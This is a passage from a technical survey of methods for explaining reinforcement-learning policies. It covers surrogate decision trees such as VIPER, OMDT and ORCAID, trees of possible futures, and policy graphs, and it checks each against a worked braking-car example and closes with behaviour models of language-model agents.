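DAgger has to query the original policy on new states, so logs of past behaviour are not enough. It also lets trees that may perform badly control the agent, which usually restricts it to simulators. A simpler option is to disturb the original policy and record how it recovers. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026) added random noise to the actions of a network that balances a pole on a cart, so that the recorded runs included near-failures. A tree of depth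 7 fitted to these runs kept the pole up for all 1,000 steps in each of 50 test episodes. However, this was a small student project on an easy task. Noise does not replace DAgger in general, because a tree can make the same error several times in a row, such as braking late, and random noise rarely does this.

### Weighting errors by their cost

DAgger treats all disagreements as equally bad. VIPER, a method from Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, also uses the original policy's Q-values, with the aim of producing trees small enough for formal verification. It repeats four steps:

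1. Run the current policy for several episodes. This is the original policy in the first round and the latest tree afterwards.
2. Label every state with the original policy's action and add it to the data.
3. Draw a new training set from the data, choosing each state with a probability proportional to V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a).
4. Fit a tree to this training set with CART.

After the last round, VIPER returns the tree that performed best in testing.

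The weight in step 3 is the difference between the value of the state and the Q-value of the worst action there. This is the most expected return the agent can lose by taking one wrong action and then following the original policy. The table gives the weights for part of a run by the surrogate "brake if d ≤ 9". In all four states, the car is moving at 10 m/s and the original policy would brake.

| Distance left (m) | Surrogate's action | V(s) | Lowest Q-value | Weight |
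|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | hold | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | hold | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | hold | 0 | −100 | 100 |
| 9 | brake | −100 | −100 | 0 |

Only failing to brake at 10 m makes the car cross the line, and the original policy's run never includes that state. DAgger collects it, but gives it no more weight than the two states where the error is harmless. VIPER needs both the tree's own runs and the weights to single out the error that makes the car cross.

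At each state on the surrogate's run, we can calculate the value of the state minus the Q-value of the action the surrogate chose. Bastani and colleagues prove that these differences add up to the return that the surrogate loses compared with the original policy. The Q-value is the expected reward plus the value of the next state, so each difference is V(sₜ) − rₜ₊₁ − V(sₜ₊₁) on average. When the differences are added, all the values except the first cancel, which leaves V(s₀) minus the surrogate's total reward. In the car's case the sum is 0 + 0 + 100 + 0, and every later term is 0 because the car will cross the line whatever it does.

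Weighting the disagreements using Q-values gives a better guarantee than DAgger's. DAgger bounds the lost return by uTε, where u is the most return that one wrong action can lose, T is the number of steps and ε is the rate of disagreement. With Q-values, the bound becomes Tε′, where ε′ is the average of the disagreements, each multiplied by its weight. Both bounds omit a remainder that hardly grows with T, and both ε and ε′ are averaged over the states that the successive surrogates visit.

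Suppose a surrogate for the car disagrees with the original policy in 1% of states over 55 steps. With u = 100, DAgger's bound is 55. If all the disagreements occur where a single error is harmless, ε′ and the second bound are both 0. When mistakes are irreversible, DAgger's bound becomes quadratic in T, while the second stays linear as long as the surrogate is accurate in critical states. The proof requires a loss function that is convex in the surrogate's parameters, but a decision tree's loss is not convex, so VIPER follows the same procedure without the guarantee.

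Bastani and colleagues also give an example in which counting disagreements favours the worse policy. In one version, an agent starts in the middle of a row of 19 squares. Stepping down from the second-last square on the left earns 30, reaching the last square on the right earns 29.5, and reaching the last square on the left earns nothing. The original policy goes left and then down. A surrogate that always goes left agrees with it in nine of the ten squares it visits, but misses the step down and earns 0. A surrogate that always goes right disagrees in nine of ten squares and earns 29.5. VIPER's loss is lower for the second surrogate, which is the right choice for replacing the original policy, although the first describes what that policy does much more closely.

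In experiments, the weights made the trees far smaller. The original network for the Atari game Pong took the screen image as input, while the trees used seven numbers, such as the ball's position and speed. The next table shows the smallest tree that reached each score.

| Score in Pong (maximum 21) | VIPER (nodes) | DAgger (nodes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

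On a cart-pole task, a VIPER tree with a single test scored the full 200 points. A method that trained a tree during reinforcement learning, without a finished network to imitate, reached 104 after 200,000 episodes. On the simulated running robot HalfCheetah, VIPER's tree scored 4,014 against the network's 4,189, but it had 9,757 nodes. Even the 769-node tree for Pong has 385 leaves. A person can only follow individual paths through a tree of that size, although a computer can check it.

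### What the weights leave out

VIPER's weights are designed to preserve the return, which can make the tree a poor explanation of the policy. Suppose an early tree for the car brakes at 9 m, and the data contain the states in the table. Only one state has a weight above zero, so the new training set consists entirely of copies of it. The resulting tree is a single leaf that always brakes. A car controlled by this tree stops 40 m before the line and earns the same return as the original policy, although the tree agrees with that policy in only 20 of the 58 states of the normal run. Most tasks are less extreme because they also reward progress, which would give the earlier states some weight. Even then, the weights favour accuracy in states where errors greatly reduce the return over accuracy elsewhere.

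The weights can also hide the original policy's mistakes. If there are two actions and the policy takes the worse one, V(s) equals the lowest Q-value, so the weight is 0 and VIPER drops the state from its training set. This suits someone who wants a good controller, but an inspector looking for faults in the network needs those states.

Many training algorithms produce action probabilities but no Q-values. For these, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability as a stand-in. The weight is then the log-probability of the chosen action minus that of the least likely one, which measures how confident the policy is. Under some training methods, confidence reflects the cost of an error, but it need not. Suppose the car's network computes its braking probability as 1/(1 + e^(−score)), where the score is v²/10 + 2 − d. The weight is then the absolute value of the score. At 10 m/s,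 it is 38 with 50 m left, where an error is harmless, and 2 with 10 m left, where an error is disastrous. Anyone who uses the stand-in should first check it against the measured cost of wrong actions in a few states.

### When the tree is too small for the policy

A small tree may be unable to copy the original policy, however good the data are. In *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, Vos and Verwer (2023) measured the resulting loss of reward by comparing VIPER with the best tree of the same size. Their method, OMDT, solves a single optimisation problem instead of imitating a policy. Some variables describe the tree, and others give the discounted frequency of each action in each state. The objective is the total reward at these frequencies. The constraints make the frequencies consistent with the transition probabilities and set an action's frequency to zero unless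 the tree chooses it in that state. If the solver finishes, it has proved that no better tree of that depth exists.

The difference is large in a frozen-lake task, where an agent must cross a 12 × 12 grid without falling into holes. The ice is slippery, so each move goes in the intended direction or to either side with equal probability. With at most eight leaves per tree, VIPER scored 0.19 and OMDT 0.68, on a scale where random actions score 0 and the best possible policy scores 1. Vos and Verwer plotted the paths from 10,000 runs and found that the original policy often crosses the right-hand side of the grid, so VIPER used leaves to copy its actions there. But an agent following VIPER's tree never reached that side, and the tree had too few remaining leaves to avoid the holes on the left.

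Those leaves are wasted only if the tree is meant to replace the original policy. They are useful to someone who wants to know what the original policy does, because much of its behaviour takes place on the right-hand side. OMDT's tree is the better controller, but it contains no information about the network.

After two hours of computing, OMDT matched or beat VIPER on 11 of 13 tasks. It was slightly worse on a task about maintaining computers in a network, and much worse on Tic-Tac-Toe (0.43 against 0.80), which has 2,424 states. Its eight-leaf trees came close to the best unrestricted policy in 8 of the 13 tasks. In a three-dimensional navigation task, a tree that copied the optimal policy exactly needed 68 tests, while an OMDT tree with 7 tests earned the same return.

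Some of VIPER's shortfall comes from CART's greedy search, although Vos and Verwer attribute it to imitation. In their XOR task, the right action depends on a combination of features that no single test reveals. VIPER scored 0.34 and OMDT 1.00. An eight-leaf tree can earn the full score, so it is large enough to copy the optimal policy, and a less greedy fitting method could have found such a tree by imitation. OMDT is hard to use mainly because it requires every transition probability and reward, whereas VIPER needs only a simulator and the original policy.

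### Linear models in the leaves

Policies for robots and vehicles often output numbers, such as how hard to brake. An ordinary tree gives one constant output per leaf, so its output jumps at every threshold. In the pole-balancing study by Al-Tamari and Kadour, the network applied force smoothly, while the tree rapidly switched the force's direction. The pole stayed up, but this could wear out a real machine.

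A linear model tree avoids many of these jumps by fitting a linear formula in each leaf. Gjærum and colleagues built one for a network that docks a ship. The network takes nine features as input, such as the ship's speed and its distance from the berth, and sets five outputs: the force and angle of two rotating thrusters and the force of a third. The researchers first fitted the tree to random states from the whole feature space, then let it steer the ship and added data from the episodes that ended in a collision. They limited the number of leaves, not the depth, and split the leaf where a split would reduce the error most, with a little randomness in the choice, so the tree could grow deep where the policy is complicated and stay shallow elsewhere.

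The finished tree had 681 leaves at depths between 5 and 15. Its average error was between 7.6% and 9.3% of each output's range, and it crashed about 3% more often than the network. When only the tree crashed, the two paths were usually similar until the end. They differed most in episodes where the network crashed, so the tree is least reliable for explaining the network's failures. Gjærum and colleagues suggest that a large disagreement between the tree and the network could trigger an alarm for a human supervisor.

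To explain an action, they multiply each feature by its weight in the current leaf and divide by the sum of the products' absolute values. They acknowledge that this ignores the tests on the path to the leaf. It also leaves out the formula's constant, so the absolute values of the shares always add up to 100%. If a leaf's formula is nearly constant, a feature that barely affects the output can get a large share, while the tests that determined which constant applies get no credit. A user should therefore see the path as well as the leaf's weights. Each output also gets its own explanation, although the force and angle of one thruster act together.

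### Slanted splits and merged regions

ORCAID, the 2026 method that turns local linear models into rules, also allows slanted tests, which combine several features. For the car, one such tree first tests whether the speed is above 5 m/s. If so, the car brakes when d ≤ 1.5v − 3, and otherwise when d ≤ 0.5v + 2. With these three tests, the car never brakes late and brakes at most 0.625 m early at any speed up to 10 m/s. A tree whose tests each used one feature needed 31 tests for the same accuracy.

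A policy that balances a pole spends most of its time with the pole nearly upright, and these similar states would dominate the fit. *ORCAID* therefore groups the visited states into clusters, picks cluster centres at random, adds a little noise and queries the policy at the resulting points. Regions the agent visits only briefly can then count as much in the fit as those where it spends most of its time.

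ORCAID finds a slanted split by drawing many random planes through recorded states and fitting a linear model on each side of every plane. It keeps the plane with the lowest error and adjusts it with an evolutionary search. After building the tree, it merges neighbouring regions if one linear model fits both well enough, and removes features that barely affect the error. It then runs the surrogate as in DAgger and adds to the data only states where the surrogate's action is far from the policy's. On a version of Mountain Car with continuous actions, this produced two rules that performed as well as the network. One of them sets the acceleration to 0.8x + 0.4, where x is the car's scaled position.

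The next table compares ORCAID with ordinary regression trees and with Cubist, an older method that combines single-feature tests with linear models. Each cell gives the return as a percentage of the network's, the mean squared error of the actions (in thousandths), and the size. Errors are comparable only within a row.

| Task | ORCAID | Ordinary tree | Cubist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 98 / 17 / 24 | 99 / 20 / 185 | 97 / 22 / 49 |
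| Pendulum | 92 / 24 / 59 | 93 / 37 / 1,625 | 95 / 21 / 250 |
| Lunar Lander | 90 / 71 / 316 | 39 / 102 / 4,099 | 88 / 64 / 1,161 |
| Inverted Pendulum | 84 / 15 / 19 | 85 / 7 / 848 | 82 / 8 / 27 |
| Inverted Double Pendulum | 103 / 12 / 146 | 5 / 42 / 4,147 | 69 / 12 / 1,595 |
| Reacher | 80 / 3 / 457 | 56 / 7 / 3,328 | 81 / 2 / 4,820 |
| Swimmer | 90 / 59 / 62 | 95 / 58 / 2,384 | 101 / 36 / 2,761 |
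| Hopper | 89 / 51 / 720 | 17 / 56 / 4,238 | 86 / 46 / 850 |
| Half Cheetah | 78 / 51 / 3,215 | 47 / 72 / 6,032 | 85 / 42 / 7,500 |

ORCAID's clear advantage is that it has the smallest model in every row, although its Half Cheetah model is still far too big to read. (Another table in *ORCAID* gives a return of 84%, not 78%, for the same task and depth.) The results do not support the paper's claim that ORCAID is also more faithful than the alternatives, because Cubist has a lower error on seven of the nine tasks.

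The size measure also favours ORCAID. For an ordinary tree, it adds the number of features and the depth for every leaf, so it counts tests shared by several leaves more than once. A Mountain Car tree with eight leaves gets a size of 40, although its seven tests (two numbers each) and eight outputs contain only 22 numbers. Counting each of these numbers once would reduce the Mountain Car tree in the table from 185 to just under 80, still well above ORCAID's 24.

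Average error predicts return poorly in these results. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the ordinary tree's error is only 10% higher than ORCAID's, but the tree achieves 17% of the network's return, compared with 89% for ORCAID. On the double pendulum, ORCAID and Cubist have the same error and very different returns. Even a small deviation can tip a robot over, and average error does not show where deviations occur.

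*ORCAID* also reports results without some of its components. Replacing the linear models with constants lowered the return from 92% to 78% on Pendulum and from 90% to 83% on Swimmer. Leaving out the DAgger loop made no difference on Pendulum but lowered the return by 18 percentage points on Swimmer. Using only five clusters gave the lowest returns, 68% on Pendulum and 70% on Swimmer. Merging regions barely affected the return and made the models about 15 to 20% smaller. The choice of states therefore matters at least as much as the form of the leaves.

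### Pruning after fitting

Another way to get a small tree is to grow a large one and prune it. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* starts with trees of up to 1,024 leaves. Two neighbouring leaves with the same action can be merged without changing the policy. For further cuts, the method runs the tree, counts the visits to each node, removes a batch of the least-visited nodes and runs the smaller tree. If the reward has fallen too far, it undoes the cut, halves the batch and tries each half, until it has found the nodes whose removal lowers the reward too much.

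The second run is necessary because some rarely visited nodes are crucial. An agent may need an emergency action only once in many episodes and still fail without it. But the check covers only situations that occur in the test runs. If every test run of the car starts at 50 m, the car never gets close to the line at full speed, so the method can remove the leaf for that emergency without changing the reward.

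On a lunar landing task with continuous controls, pruning the tree from 1,024 leaves to 32 lowered its reward from 90% to 78% of the network's, although an intermediate tree with 116 leaves earned only 52%. Rewards varied so much between episodes that small differences mean little, but the results do suggest testing the whole series of trees before choosing one. Because the method accepts cuts according to reward, a user who wants an explanation should also measure fidelity after each cut.

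### Weighting by the return

Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues (2026), in *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control*, weight errors more simply than VIPER does. Their network decides every minute how far a wind farm should deviate from its planned output. The farm earns or loses money every quarter of an hour, depending on whether its deviation helped to balance the electricity grid. The surrogate minimises

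(1/M) Σᵢ ω(gᵢ)(aᵢ − âᵢ)²,

where M is the number of recorded states, aᵢ is the network's action, âᵢ is the surrogate's, gᵢ is the return that followed, and ω turns the return into a positive weight. This requires no Q-values and works with continuous actions.

Some situations, though, are profitable or costly whatever the farm does, so a high return does not show that the choice of action mattered. Bruninx and colleagues therefore replaced gᵢ with the extra profit compared with a simple rule based on the electricity price. For the car, the return is 0 in every normal state, so weighting by return would change nothing, while VIPER's weights single out the critical state on a late-braking run.

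The surrogate is an explainable boosting machine, which adds up one curve per feature and one heat map per chosen pair of features. Weighting reduced its costs from €0.63 to €0.58 per megawatt and quarter-hour, or almost 8%. The network's cost was €0.21, and an unweighted decision tree of depth 3 had a cost of €0.75. With or without weighting, the boosting machine reproduced 57% of the variation in the network's actions, so the weights apparently shifted errors to situations where they cost less without reducing them overall. Nobody has tested this weighting on a decision tree in the same task.

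### Choosing data, splits and depth

In *Iterative Oblique Decision Trees Deliver Explainable RL Models* (2023), Engelhardt, Oedingen and colleagues tested these choices together on seven control tasks. They took states from the original policy's runs, from the box that bounds the states in those runs, or from repeated runs of the best tree so far, much as in DAgger. The table shows the smallest depth at which a tree solved each task. "10+" means that no tree up to depth 10 solved the task.

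| Task | One feature per test, policy's runs | One feature per test, tree's runs | Slanted, policy's runs | Slanted, box | Slanted, tree's runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10+ | 1 |
| CartPole | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| CartPole swing-up | 10+ | 10+ | 10+ | 10+ | 7 |
| Lunar Lander | 10+ | 10+ | 10+ | 2 | 2 |
| Mountain Car | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Mountain Car, continuous | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 (unstable) | 1 |
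| Pendulum | 10+ | 7 | 9 | 6 | 5 |

Used alone, slanted splits and data from the tree's own runs each improved only the result for Pendulum. Together they reduced the tree's depth on five of the seven tasks and solved two that neither had solved alone. One possible explanation is that a tree needs both splits that suit the policy's boundaries and data that covers the relevant states.

Sampling from the box gave erratic results because the box includes states the agent never meets. Some are physically impossible, such as a sine and cosine that do not belong to the same angle. Others are possible, but the network's output there can be arbitrary. In Mountain Car, the network chose "push right" across a large region of the state space that its own runs never entered, and trees fitted to samples from the box learned to copy this. Sampling from a box makes sense only for studying how the network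 behaves in unfamiliar states.

Slanted tests, which combine several features, make trees shallower but harder to read. Engelhardt and colleagues solved CartPole with one test, 4.904x − 0.1829v + 19.1497θ + 1.5203ω ≤ −0.0003, where x and v are the cart's position and speed and θ and ω are the pole's angle and angular speed. The sum has no direct physical meaning. To find out which terms matter, they changed one weight at a time and measured the return. The angle mattered most and the cart's speed not at all. The sizes of the weights match this order of importance here, but in many other tests the most important feature did not have the largest weight.

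People who know the physics of a task can combine features themselves and keep ordinary tests. Al-Tamari and Kadour gave their tree the sum of the pole's angle and a multiple of its angular speed, and a threshold on this sum is a slanted boundary. For the car, the useful feature is v²/10 − d, the braking distance minus the distance left. A single test of whether this feature is at least −2 reproduces the original policy in every state. In an unfamiliar task, people may not know which combination to try.

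Plotting fidelity and return for trees of several depths helps in choosing the depth. If the curves level off too low, more depth will not help, and the remedy is to change the splits, the leaves or the data. In *ORCAID*'s Lunar Lander experiments, for example, ordinary trees earned 39% of the network's return at both depth 10 and depth 20. If only trees too deep to read are accurate enough, another option is to explain a smaller region. For cars that arrive at 9 to 11 m/s, the local rule d ≤ 2v − 8 is a single slanted test, while a tree with one feature per test would need 39 tests to be as accurate.

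## Predicting an agent's next actions with a tree of possible futures

A decision tree shows which action a policy takes in a given state, but a person approving an agent's plan also needs to know what the agent will do afterwards. Mern and colleagues therefore propose a tree of possible futures that covers only the states the agent can reach from its current one. They designed it for tasks in which a person, such as an analyst working with an automated system to defend a computer network, approves each action or carries out the agent's recommendations.

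### Building the tree

The method needs a simulator, a program that takes a state and an action and returns a possible next state and reward. It also needs a policy that gives a Q-value or a probability for every action. The tree grows as follows:

1. Put many copies of the current state, say 1,000, in the root node and label the node with the policy's action there.
2. Apply that action to every copy in the simulator. If chance plays a part, the copies end up in different states. Drop any copy whose episode has ended.
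3. Query the policy in each new state and rank the actions by how often it chooses them.
4. Make one node for the most common action and put all the copies in it. A copy in state s that has to take the node's action a loses max Q(s, ·) − Q(s, a). Add up these losses.
5. If the total exceeds a threshold, start again with nodes for the two most common actions, then three, and so on up to a limit. Copies whose own action has no node go to the node where they lose least.
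6. Repeat from step 2 for each new node until the tree reaches a set depth. Leave nodes with too few copies as they are.

Each node shows its action, an estimate of its Q-value and the share of copies that reached it. This share estimates the probability of the sequence of actions leading to the node. The node also stores the states that led to the action, which a user can view as individual examples or as an average. With 1,000 copies, a share of 10% has a standard error of about one percentage point if the simulator is accurate.

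Nothing is random for the car that must stop before a line, so the tree is a single chain of 38 "hold" nodes and 20 "brake" nodes, each with a probability of 1. Randomness adds branches only if it changes the policy's action. If wind altered the car's speed slightly but the policy still braked at the same steps, the tree would remain a chain.

Mern and colleagues distinguish their method from Monte Carlo tree search, which also simulates sequences of actions from the current state. Monte Carlo tree search looks for a good action, so its tree includes actions that the planner is only trying out. A tree of futures follows one fixed policy, so it can serve as a forecast.

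### What merging can hide

Merging keeps the tree small, but it can remove actions that the policy would take. Suppose the car's brakes grip harder on one braking step in ten, reducing the speed by 1 m/s instead of 0.5. The car brakes at 10 m/s with 12 m left. About 900 of the 1,000 copies are then at 9.5 m/s with 11.025 m left, and the policy brakes again. The other 100 or so are at 9 m/s with 11.05 m left. They need only 8.1 + 2 = 10.1 m, so the policy holds their speed.

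Braking adds no loss for these 100 copies, because the car stops before the line either way. The total loss is 0, and the tree shows a single "brake" node with a probability of 1 instead of 0.9. The next simulated step applies the brakes to all 1,000 copies, including those for which the policy would have held. By the sixth node below the root, 47% of the copies are in states where the policy would hold, but the node still shows only "brake".

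As with VIPER's weights, the tree preserves the return but may lose harmless differences in behaviour. Mern and colleagues let users choose another measure of distance, and a user who wants to forecast actions could count disagreements. The 100 copies would then get their own node if the threshold were below 100.

### Results in a grid world

Mern and colleagues first tested the trees in a grid world, where an agent tries to reach a goal and avoid traps. The agent loses 1 point per step, gains 10 for reaching the goal and loses 5 for hitting a trap. In the standard setting, a move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.9, and otherwise the agent takes a random action. The standard tree starts with 1,000 copies, expands only nodes with at least 250 copies, and has a maximum depth of 10. The agent followed the tree to a leaf, then followed the original policy for the rest of the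 episode. Each result below comes from 2,500 trees.

| Setting | Change in return (%) | Average depth of leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: success 0.9, 4 actions, maximum depth 10 | −4.4 ± 1.0 | 4.2 |
| Success 0.5 | +4.5 ± 4.7 | 4.4 |
| Success 0.7 | −8.0 ± 4.0 | 4.4 |
| Success 1.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| 8 actions | −2.6 ± 0.4 | 2.6 |
| 16 actions | −1.0 ± 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Maximum depth 3 | −1.3 ± 0.9 | 2.0 |
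| Maximum depth 5 | −2.9 ± 1.0 | 3.5 |

When moves are deterministic, using the tree does not reduce performance. With a success rate of 0.5, both policies perform very badly, and the difference between them is within the margin of error.

The other rows are harder to interpret because the original policy takes over sooner when the tree is shallow. Dividing each loss by the average leaf depth gives between 0.65% and 1.05% per step for the standard setting and the last four rows, so depth explains most of the differences among them. Depth also complicates the results for the merging threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.005 to 0.1 allows cruder merging, yet the loss fell from 5.7% to 3.1%, probably because the average leaf depth was 3.1 instead of 4.2. A fairer test would keep every tree in control for the same number of steps.

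### Vaccine planning and the comparison with LIME

In a second task, an agent chooses the order in which cities start vaccinating during an epidemic. One city begins with 25% of its people infected and the others with up to 10%. The disease spreads along the traffic between cities, and the agent stops acting once five cities have a vaccination programme. Mern and colleagues built trees with 2,000 copies from 100 random starting states. The original network scored −149.8 on average and the trees scored −152.2, which is 1.6% worse. A linear surrogate fitted with LIME on 2,000 samples scored −184.2, which is 23% worse than the network.

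These scores do not show that the tree is the better explanation, because the two surrogates controlled the agent in different ways. After the root action, the agent takes whichever of the tree's available branches the original network rates highest in the actual state. LIME's linear model has to choose every action without the network's help. A tree that listed all eight actions at every node would never restrict the network's choice, so it would score the same as the original network but be useless for predicting the agent's actions.

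The tree's score shows that a restricted set of actions is enough to earn nearly the full return. One could compare the explanations by using both surrogates to predict the network's actions without consulting it. The tree would predict the most common branch, and LIME the action with the highest score. Alternatively, the network could choose among LIME's few highest-scoring actions, which would give LIME the same help the tree had.

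Restricting the network keeps the agent to branches that an operator has approved, at least until it reaches a leaf, where the program can build a new tree. Without this restriction, the network may take an action that merging removed.

The average states in the trees' nodes also showed that the vaccine policy preferred to start with cities where many people could still catch the disease, rather than the most heavily infected ones. This gave the vaccine time to work. In a third task, an agent defends a simulated computer network with four local networks and a data server. The tree showed that the agent mostly kept scanning one local network and cleaned a workstation only after detecting malware. An analyst can check a pattern like this far more easily than the neural network that produced it.

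### When outcomes branch widely

A tree of futures stays shallow if the policy's actions depend heavily on chance. Suppose two actions are equally likely at every step and too different to merge. With 1,000 copies, each node holds 500 copies after one step, 250 after two and 125 after three. If a node needs at least 250 copies to grow, the tree stops after three steps. Reaching ten steps would take 128,000 copies and produce 1,024 leaves. With five equally likely actions, 1,000 copies would leave only 200 in each node after the first step, so the tree would stop there.

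Users can lower the minimum, but the probabilities are then estimated from fewer copies. They can also merge more, at the risk of hiding real alternatives. The trees in *SPOTting the Future* must cover the same number of possible sequences. For such tasks, forecasting a few steps, or an event such as "the car crosses the line", is more realistic than listing action sequences.

### When there is no simulator

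Robots and vehicles operate in places that nobody can simulate exactly. One solution is to train a neural network, called a world model, to predict the next state. In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) tested this in Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes onto targets. They trained predictors on up to 50,000 recorded steps and counted a prediction as correct only if all of the next five actions were right.

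For two agents that do not search ahead with a model, the predictor received the result of running the policy for five steps inside a learned world model. When the world model was accurate, the predictor forecast these agents' actions better than those of agents that plan explicitly, even when it had access to the latter's plans. Access to the plans still helped greatly. For MuZero, which simulates possible moves before acting, it raised the accuracy from 40% to 87%.

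Chung and colleagues then made the world model worse by shrinking it, making the game ignore a quarter of the agent's actions, or displaying the agent's position inaccurately. Action forecasts made by running the policy in the model generally lost more accuracy than those based on the agents' own plans. The small model, for instance, let the agent push a box through a wall. In such impossible states, a policy may act in ways it never would in the real game. A tree of futures built with a poor world model has the same weakness, and its probabilities look exact however inaccurate the model is.

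### Graphs built from recorded transitions

Another remedy is to use recorded experience instead of a simulator. Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, summarise a policy as an abstract policy graph. Each node is a group of states that the agent treats alike, called an abstract state, and each edge gives the probability of moving between groups. The graph covers the whole policy, so a user can follow it forward from any node, whereas a tree of futures starts from one state.

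Their algorithm takes a deterministic policy, its value function and a set of recorded transitions. It discards transitions in which the policy would now act differently, and groups the remaining states by action. It then measures how strongly each yes-or-no feature affects the average value within a group:

importance = (q₀ − q₁) √(p₀p₁)

Here p₀ and p₁ are the shares of states in which the feature is 0 or 1, and q₀ and q₁ are the average values of those states. If a feature splits a group in half and the averages are 10 and 4, the importance is 6 × 0.5 = 3. The algorithm repeatedly splits the group with the largest absolute importance until every importance is below a threshold. It then counts how often the recorded transitions lead from each group to each other group.

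Topin and Veloso tested the graphs on a made-up production task in which an agent must make some items before it can make others. In one graph, a node contained exactly the states in which the agent had items 2 and 3, and the node's action was to make item 1. Item 1 required both of those items, so a supervisor could confirm that the agent had learned the rule. With only 10% of the non-terminal states as data, the graphs identified which features mattered in a state more than 93% of the time. The number of nodes grew far more slowly than the number of states, which reached about a billion in the largest task.

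The graph's forecasts assume that the next group depends only on the current one. They were consistently right in deterministic versions of the production task, but when outcomes were random they became steadily less accurate with more steps. The car shows that the assumption can fail even without randomness. The value function is a poor guide to grouping the car's states, because all 58 states on its normal run have a value of 0. As a result, no feature is important and the graph has just two nodes before the end of the run, "hold" and "brake". Of the 38 hold states, 37 lead to another hold state and one leads to braking, so the graph gives the car a 1 in 38 chance of starting to brake at every step. This makes the average number of hold steps correct, but the graph assigns a probability of only about 1% to exactly 38 hold steps, which is what always happens.

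People can also define the groups themselves. In *Intention-aware policy graphs*, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024) build graphs from observed states and actions alone, without access to the policy or its rewards. The user describes states in terms they understand and suggests aims the agent may have, such as delivering soup. The method then calculates how far the agent appears to intend each aim at any moment, which helps to show what the agent is trying to do as well as what comes next. The result depends on choosing the terms well. A decision tree can choose the groups automatically, but Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues warn that its thresholds may be arbitrary and mean nothing to the user.

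### Strategic states as intermediate goals

Listing every action can obscure where an agent is heading. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu, 2022) therefore looks for intermediate goals. The method groups states into meta-states based on how the policy moves among those states, then picks out strategic states, which the agent tends to pass through on its way to other meta-states.

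The algorithm first finds the most likely path between every pair of states. It gives each transition a length of −log p, where p is the transition's probability under the policy. The lengths along a path add up to −log of the path's probability, so the shortest path is the most likely one. For each state s and meta-state Φ, the algorithm then counts C(s, Φ), the number of these paths that start at another state in Φ, pass through s and end outside Φ.

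To form the meta-states, the algorithm minimises

Σ_Φ Σ_{s∈Φ} [(s − c_Φ)² − ηC(s, Φ)].

In this formula, s is a set of coordinates that places states close together if the policy connects them well, and c_Φ is the centre of the meta-state. The weight η rewards putting a state in a meta-state if many paths out of that meta-state pass through the state. Within each meta-state, the algorithm selects strategic states one at a time, favouring states with a high C that are far from those already chosen.

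In a grid with four rooms, the meta-states matched the rooms almost perfectly and the strategic states were the doorways. VIPER's groups, which depend on the action taken, were scattered across the rooms. This is a clear success, although Luss and colleagues had set the number of meta-states to four. They suggest choosing this number partly by what people find understandable, so the method does not determine how many stages a policy has.

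The method works less well when nothing in the agent's movement marks the important moment. If someone groups the car's 38 hold states together, the last one, at 13 m, is the natural strategic state because it lies on all 740 paths from the other 37 to the 20 braking states. But every transition on the run has a probability of 1, and the method does not use actions to form groups, so it has no basis for dividing the run where braking begins.

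For larger tasks, Luss and colleagues use only states within a set number of moves from the current one. With five actions per move, eight moves could lead to 5⁸, or about 390,000, states. In a small version of Pac-Man, many sequences lead to the same state, so the number of states grew more like it would with two or three actions per move, which would give roughly 250 to 6,600 states. The method still needs a simulator unless the transition probabilities are known. Its results also depend on the move limit. When the limit varied from three to six moves, Pac-Man's position in the main strategic state shifted by 0.7 to 1.3 squares on average, and the ghost's by up to 2.6.

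Luss and colleagues tested the explanations on people with technical backgrounds. They trained one Pac-Man policy to eat food and another to hunt the ghost, and participants had to guess which policy an explanation described. Each person saw ten explanations based on strategic states and ten based on VIPER's rules, with pictures to make the rules easier to read. Of 37 responses, the researchers removed five that appeared to be duplicates. Participants were significantly more accurate with strategic states than with VIPER's rules (p = 0.01). They marked fewer than 5% of the strategic-state explanations as unclear, compared with more than 25% of VIPER's.

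The study supports using strategic states to recognise an agent's goal. The task favoured strategic states, though, because they are pictures of intermediate goals, while VIPER's rules specify which action to take where. Participants did not have to predict the agent's next move, for which rules about actions might have been more useful.

### Models of language-model agents

Agents built on large language models search files, run commands and call other software. Their state includes a long text history, so no short list of features describes it, and a simulator of everything they might encounter is rarely available. But records of their runs are plentiful, and in 2026 several groups used these records to build graphs of the agents' behaviour.

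In *ATLAS*, Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 runs of a security-testing agent on each of 12 practice machines. A language model sorted the actions and their results into general categories, such as "looked for information" or "found something useful". A standard algorithm then arranged the sequences in a tree and merged nodes with similar futures to produce a Markov chain, a graph with a probability on each edge. In one chain, after the agent had found all it needed, it made further checks 70% of the time before using what it had found. A log of a single run would not have shown how common this was.

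The full chains are still hard to read, so Lopez-Miguel and colleagues remove states that do not lead to success and merge loops. This reduced one chain from 57 states to 7 and another from 41 to 7. In the second chain, merging hid a step that was important for success. They also used the chains to suggest one step at a time to a smaller language model, which succeeded in 38% of runs instead of 2%. The chains therefore contain useful information about completing the tasks, but this result does not measure how well they predict the original agent. The work covers only one kind of task, and they have yet to run user studies.

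Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, tested prediction on records from several kinds of agent. Their graphs have one state for each type of activity, such as "search" or "edit", plus a starting state, which gave 7 to 43 states across 12 datasets. On five of the datasets, knowing the last activity reduced the average uncertainty about the next one from 2.44 to 0.93 bits, roughly like going from five equally likely options to two. Using a longer history reduced it further, to 0.73 bits, so the last activity alone leaves out some useful information, as it does for the car.

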